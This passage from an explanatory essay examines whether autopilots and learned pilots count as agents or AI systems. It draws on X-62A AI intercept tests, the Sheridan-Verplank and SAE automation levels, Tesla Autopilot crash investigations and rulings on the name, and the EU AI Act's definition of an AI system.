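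The Air Force removed the first limit in April 2026. An infrared sensor on the X-62A tracked a live T-38 jet and fed its position to an AI agent, which steered the aircraft to intercept it. Earlier tests had relied heavily on simulated sensor data, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026), which reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) accurately calls this a closed loop, since each turn changed what the sensor picked up next. Neither announcement gives the number of failed attempts or mentions a target that tried to escape, so the tests show that the loop works but not how well it would work in combat.

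People keep control over these machines in several ways. Test pilots fly aboard the X-62A and can disengage the agent, according to a report on tests of missile-evasion software (The Aviationist, 2026). Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes a second test programme that April, which included safety rules meant to keep an agent within limits set by its users. In July DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's research agency, announced that an AI agent was also flying a modified standard F-16. The pilot uses a switch to change between human and AI control. The conversion left the jet's core software unchanged, so the learned pilot is a new layer on top of the older control systems.

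These are still experiments, but no longer rare. AI systems now routinely fly mock dogfights within visual range, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, and combat at longer distances is next. InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026) reported in October that the X-62A's organizers wanted three research projects for the 2027 and 2028 financial years and received more than 30 proposals.

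The tests disagree about learned pilots. Orseau and colleagues' method should favour calling one an agent, for the same reason as AlphaGo's network, while Kenton and colleagues would generally attribute the pilot's adaptation to its training. A learned pilot may also choose each manoeuvre without comparing alternatives, in which case it fails Adlam and colleagues' standard. An airliner's flight management computer comes closer to meeting that standard.

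### Goals from above, means from below

The table applies three of the formal tests and the textbook types to the layers and the four cases. Its verdicts are inferences from each test's conditions.

| System | Textbook type | Adapts if its actions have different effects (Kenton) | Simpler description (Orseau) | Compares actions (Adlam) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner and outer loops | Reflex, some with memory | No | Borderline | No |
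| Mode logic | Reflex with memory | No | Device | No |
| Flight management computer | Goal-based or utility-based | Only to changes it can represent | Agent | Yes, among a few |
| Automatic landing | Reflex with memory | No | Borderline | No |
| X-15 controller | Learning, in a very narrow sense | To stronger or weaker controls, but not reversed ones | Borderline | No |
| Original MCAS | Reflex with memory | No | Device | No |
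| Garmin Autoland | Goal-based or utility-based | Only to changes it can represent | Agent | Yes, when selecting an airport |
| Learned fighter pilot | Learning during training | Only together with its training | Agent | Depends on the design |

None of these autopilots meets Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for agency. Their computers and sensors do not build or repair one another, and people set the standard for a successful flight. An autopilot does have more at stake than a thermostat, because a crash would destroy it.

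That last fact is the main reason for calling every autopilot a controller. The crew chooses the destination, the airline puts a price on each minute of flight, and Garmin's engineers decided that Autoland should try to land. On this view, better planning makes an autopilot a better instrument, just as better sensors improved Jonas's torpedo. But people rarely choose all their own goals either. A dispatcher tells an airline captain where to fly, and nobody calls the captain a controller. The difference is that the captain can reject the assignment, or give it up for something more important, such as a sick passenger. Ackoff reserved the word "purposeful" for systems that can change their ends in this way, and no autopilot described here can.

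An autopilot can be called a limited agent because it selects the means, but the term should be restricted to machines that predict the results of several courses of action and choose one because of the prediction. If selecting the means were enough, an inner loop that selects an elevator angle and a thermostat that selects "on" would also qualify, and "agent" would add nothing to "controller". The flight management computer meets the stricter test when it chooses speeds and descent points, and Autoland meets it when it chooses an airport. Ackoff's "goal-seeking" class, in which he put systems with automatic pilots, also fits these cases best.

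The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because each layer's goal is a means for the layer above. An inner loop takes 1.4 degrees of extra pitch as its setpoint. The altitude loop uses that pitch to return to 3,000 feet, and the flight management computer uses 3,000 feet as a step toward the runway. Before December 2025, pilots had always chosen the runway on the King Air, and the automation served that choice. When the cabin lost pressure, the automation selected the runway, while the pilots still decided whether to let it finish.

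## How standards, courts and laws draw the line, 1978–2026

Since 1978 engineers have graded divisions of work like the one between Autoland and the King Air's pilots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. They set out ten ways to divide a job between a person and a computer:

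| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out what the person has decided |
| 2 | Lists the options |
| 3 | Lists the options and suggests one |
| 4 | Selects an action, which the person may or may not take |
| 5 | Selects an action and takes it if the person approves |
| 6 | Selects an action and gives the person time to stop it |
| 7 | Does the whole job and reports afterwards |
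| 8 | Does the whole job and reports only if asked |
| 9 | Does the whole job and decides whether to report |
| 10 | Decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to report |

The scale measures who selects the action, who can veto it and who is told about it, and a very simple machine can rank high on all three. On the King Air, Autoland was at roughly level 6, because the pilots could stop it. A thermostat ranks higher, because it heats the room without asking or telling anyone. A program that diagnosed rare diseases better than any doctor but left the treatment to the doctor would be at level 3 or 4.

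### Six levels of driving

Carmakers and their regulators use a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body. The current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), has six levels. A summary table published with the original 2014 standard separates the levels by who steers and controls the speed, who watches the road, and who takes over when something goes wrong.

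| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver and system | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | System | System | Driver, when the system asks |
| 4 | System, in some conditions | System | System |
| 5 | System, wherever a person could drive | System | System |

The biggest step is from Level 2 to Level 3. A Level 2 car may steer and brake for an hour without help, but the driver is still responsible for noticing a stopped lorry ahead. At Level 3, the driver can stop watching the road but must respond to a request to take over.

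In an intermediate edition, SAE International (2016) explained the levels as layers of control loops, much like those of an airliner. Level 1 automates part of the innermost loop, either steering or speed, and Level 2 automates both. From Level 3, the system also handles all of the next loop, which detects and responds to objects and events. The standard leaves out the layer above, which covers "whether, when and where to travel". A car whose passenger always chooses the destination can therefore be at Level 5, the top of the scale, even though it never makes the kind of choice that Autoland made in Colorado.

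SAE's levels of driving automation don't measure intelligence either. A shuttle that follows a painted line round a closed campus at walking pace and stops for obstacles could be Level 4 if nobody has to supervise it. Software that can drive through a busy city centre is Level 2 if its maker requires a driver to watch the road.

### What Tesla's Autopilot does

Tesla began selling Autopilot in the mid-2010s and described it as a Level 2 system. It combined a controller that held the driver's chosen speed, or a chosen distance behind a slower car, with another that kept the car in its lane.

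A crash near Los Angeles in January 2018 shows how these controllers could fail. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data. A Tesla was following another vehicle at about 21 mph in a carpool lane when that vehicle moved right to avoid a parked fire engine. The Tesla's driver assistance system recognized no vehicle ahead and accelerated towards its setpoint of 80 mph. It detected a stationary object about half a second before the impact, roughly 22 feet away. The car hit the fire engine at 31 mph, and nobody was hurt.

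The speed controller treated the gap between 21 and 80 as a large error and accelerated to reduce it, as a feedback controller does. The driver was supposed to brake or steer, but he did neither. Autopilot had been on for 29 minutes of the journey, and its sensors had detected his hands for only 78 seconds. That figure probably understates how long he was touching the wheel, because the sensors measured turning force and he said he held the wheel lightly.

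In a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, Autopilot steered a car out of its lane and into the paved wedge beside a highway exit. The NTSB listed the system's limitations as part of the probable cause. It also cited the driver's failure to respond, which it attributed to distraction, probably by a game on his phone, and to "overreliance" on the automation.

### What the name led drivers to expect

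The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration examined 956 crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot had allegedly been in use. Its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) identifies 211 in which the front of the Tesla struck something in its path, killing 14 people in total. For 109 of these crashes, investigators could determine how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. In 59 of them, it was five seconds or more.

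Tesla had recalled every car with Autopilot in December 2023 to strengthen its warnings. NHTSA still objected to the name, which it said "elicits the idea of drivers not being in control". Rival manufacturers mostly used words like "assist" and "team". But NHTSA's crash data cannot show how much the name contributed to crashes. NHTSA also found that Tesla's checks on drivers' attention were unusually weak and that Autosteer switched itself off when a driver adjusted the wheel, which discouraged drivers from sharing the steering. The driver who hit the fire engine knew that the car did not fully drive itself, and had told the NTSB that "Autopilot" was an inaccurate name for that reason. He also called the system reliable, which may have mattered more than the name.

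Tesla defended the name Autopilot by pointing to its origin in aviation. When California drafted a rule listing "auto-pilot" among terms that might suggest a self-driving car, Tesla replied that its system did not make a car autonomous "any more than its namesake makes an aircraft autonomous", Electrek reported. In July 2020 a German court barred the company from making some of its claims about the system. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, responded on Twitter by again citing the name's aviation origin, according to InsideHook's *The Controversy Over Tesla Autopilot, Explained*.

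Tesla described aircraft autopilots correctly. An airliner's crew enters the destination, watches the modes and takes over when necessary. But the comparison only helps if car buyers know this, and many people think an autopilot flies the plane by itself. Pilots also usually have more time to respond than drivers do. In 50 of the 109 crashes NHTSA analyzed, the hazard was visible for less than five seconds, while a crew cruising at 35,000 feet can usually take longer than that to work out what the automation is doing.

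### Rulings on the name

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers in the state, brought a case against Tesla over its advertising. An administrative law judge ruled against the company after a five-day hearing in July 2025, and the DMV adopted the judge's findings that December. The department's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) announces that the names "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", a more advanced package, were both misleading and unlawful. The case also covered Tesla's advertising of a system designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

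According to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*, the judge called the name "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false" but placed "Autopilot" in a "long but unlawful tradition" of misleading people through ambiguity. This distinction seems right, because "Autopilot" has an accurate meaning, which Tesla relied on, as well as a looser one that a buyer might have in mind.

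The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) permanently stayed one suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to avoid the other. In January 2026 Tesla discontinued Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada, according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading ‘Autopilot’ marketing* (2026). The following month the DMV confirmed in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that the company had stopped using the name in its Californian marketing.

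Tesla also sued to reverse the finding, which stands unless a court overturns it. It argued that nobody could buy or use the features without seeing repeated statements that the features did not make the car autonomous, and that the department had called no consumers as witnesses and relied mainly on one law professor (filing quoted in KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute*, 2026). The lack of consumer witnesses is a fair criticism. But a poll Tesla commissioned for the hearing found, according to Electrek, that the names at least partly confused about a third of buyers.

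Courts have also considered Autopilot in lawsuits over crashes. In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible for a death in Key Largo, Florida, where a driver had gone through a junction at about 62 mph while reaching for his phone. The jury awarded $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages, and the trial judge upheld the award in February 2026 (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). The case is on appeal, and in July the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and its allies asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict.

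Tesla did better against drivers suing over "Full Self-Driving". A federal appeals court ruled that they could not sue as a group, because nothing proved they had all seen the same statement on Tesla's website (Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*). The court did not decide whether the statement was false, and the drivers have asked the full court to reconsider (Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*).

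### The European definition of an AI system

European lawmakers had to define artificial intelligence because the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies only to AI systems and to the general-purpose models behind some of them. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy, has explicit or implicit objectives, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", such as predictions or decisions, that can affect its physical or virtual surroundings. The system may continue to adapt once in use, but it doesn't have to.

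The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, uses nearly the same words for objectives, inference and outputs. It says in a separate sentence that AI systems vary in autonomy and adaptiveness, so its definition depends even more on inference.

The European Commission approved draft guidance on the EU definition in February 2025 and issued the final text that July. Under the *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), the autonomy requirement excludes only machines that people operate entirely by hand. A system that needs someone to type in the data still meets the requirement if it produces the result by itself.

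The requirement for objectives is almost as easy to meet. An explicit objective might be a cost function that the system minimizes, while an implicit one can be deduced from behaviour, much as Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow proposed in 1943. The European Commission distinguishes these internal objectives from the "intended purpose", the use the provider has in mind. Hans Jonas drew a similar but stricter distinction between having a purpose and serving one.

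Inference is the criterion that excludes some systems. A system does not qualify if it only carries out rules defined solely by people. The Commission interprets "infers how to" as covering how engineers build a system as well as what the system does in use, and it counts two families of technique. Machine learning systems derive their own rules from data, while logic- and knowledge-based systems reason from facts and rules that experts have encoded, as early medical diagnosis programs did.

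The Commission then lists four kinds of simpler system that fall outside the definition:

- Systems that speed up or approximate established methods of mathematical optimization, even if they use machine learning to do it.
- Basic data processing, such as sorting a database or calculating an average.
- Classical heuristics, such as a chess program that looks ahead through possible moves and scores the positions with a fixed formula.
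- Simple predictors, such as one that forecasts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average.

These exclusions are hard to reconcile with the rest of the guidance, which lists "search and optimisation methods" among the knowledge-based techniques that count as AI but excludes the chess program, which searches. Arthur Samuel's checkers program of the 1950s would have a better claim to count as AI, because it adjusted its scoring formula by studying past games. The Commission also suggests that long-established use may be a sign of basic data processing. A method could then stop counting as AI once it became familiar, as Minsky expected to happen with the word "intelligence".

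The Commission calls its guidance non-binding and warns against applying the definition mechanically. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle a doubtful case.

### A thermostat, an autopilot and a learned driver

A thermostat with a metal strip is not an AI system under the European Commission's definition, because it is not "computationally driven". A digital thermostat with a fixed switching rule meets that requirement. It also works by itself and has an objective of 20 degrees, but it does not meet the requirement to infer, because a person wrote its rule.

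A thermostat that learns is harder to classify. If it uses the average of last week's warm-up times to decide how early to start the boiler, it resembles the temperature forecaster that the Commission does not count as AI. If it finds patterns in the weather, electricity meter readings and the household's habits, it resembles the system for estimating energy consumption that the Commission gives as an example of AI. The Commission does not specify how complex the learning must be for a thermostat between these two cases to count as AI.

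The control loops of a classical autopilot are outside the definition for the same reason as the digital thermostat. Engineers chose the three terms in Minorsky's law and the strength of each. The X-15's controller changed its own gain in flight, but it would still be outside, because adaptation is optional under the Act and people wrote the rule for adjusting the gain. The airliner's flight management computer, which compares speeds and descents by cost, is probably outside too, though the case is doubtful. Optimization is on the list of AI techniques, but the computer uses well-established methods that airlines have relied on for decades.

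A learned driving system is the clearest case of a control system that qualifies as AI. The Commission names self-driving cars as an example of AI and mentions reinforcement learning as a way to improve them. The system qualifies even if its maker stops it from learning before sale, because it learned during development. Kenton and colleagues' test gives a similar result only when the observer counts the training process as part of the system.

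Whether a vehicle needs a driver does not determine whether its software is an AI system under the EU AI Act. A lane-keeping system built with machine learning has enough autonomy to meet the Act's definition at SAE Level 2, where the driver must still supervise, even though California forbids its maker to advertise the car as autonomous. A campus shuttle that follows a painted line needs no driver, but it is probably not an AI system if engineers wrote all its rules by hand.
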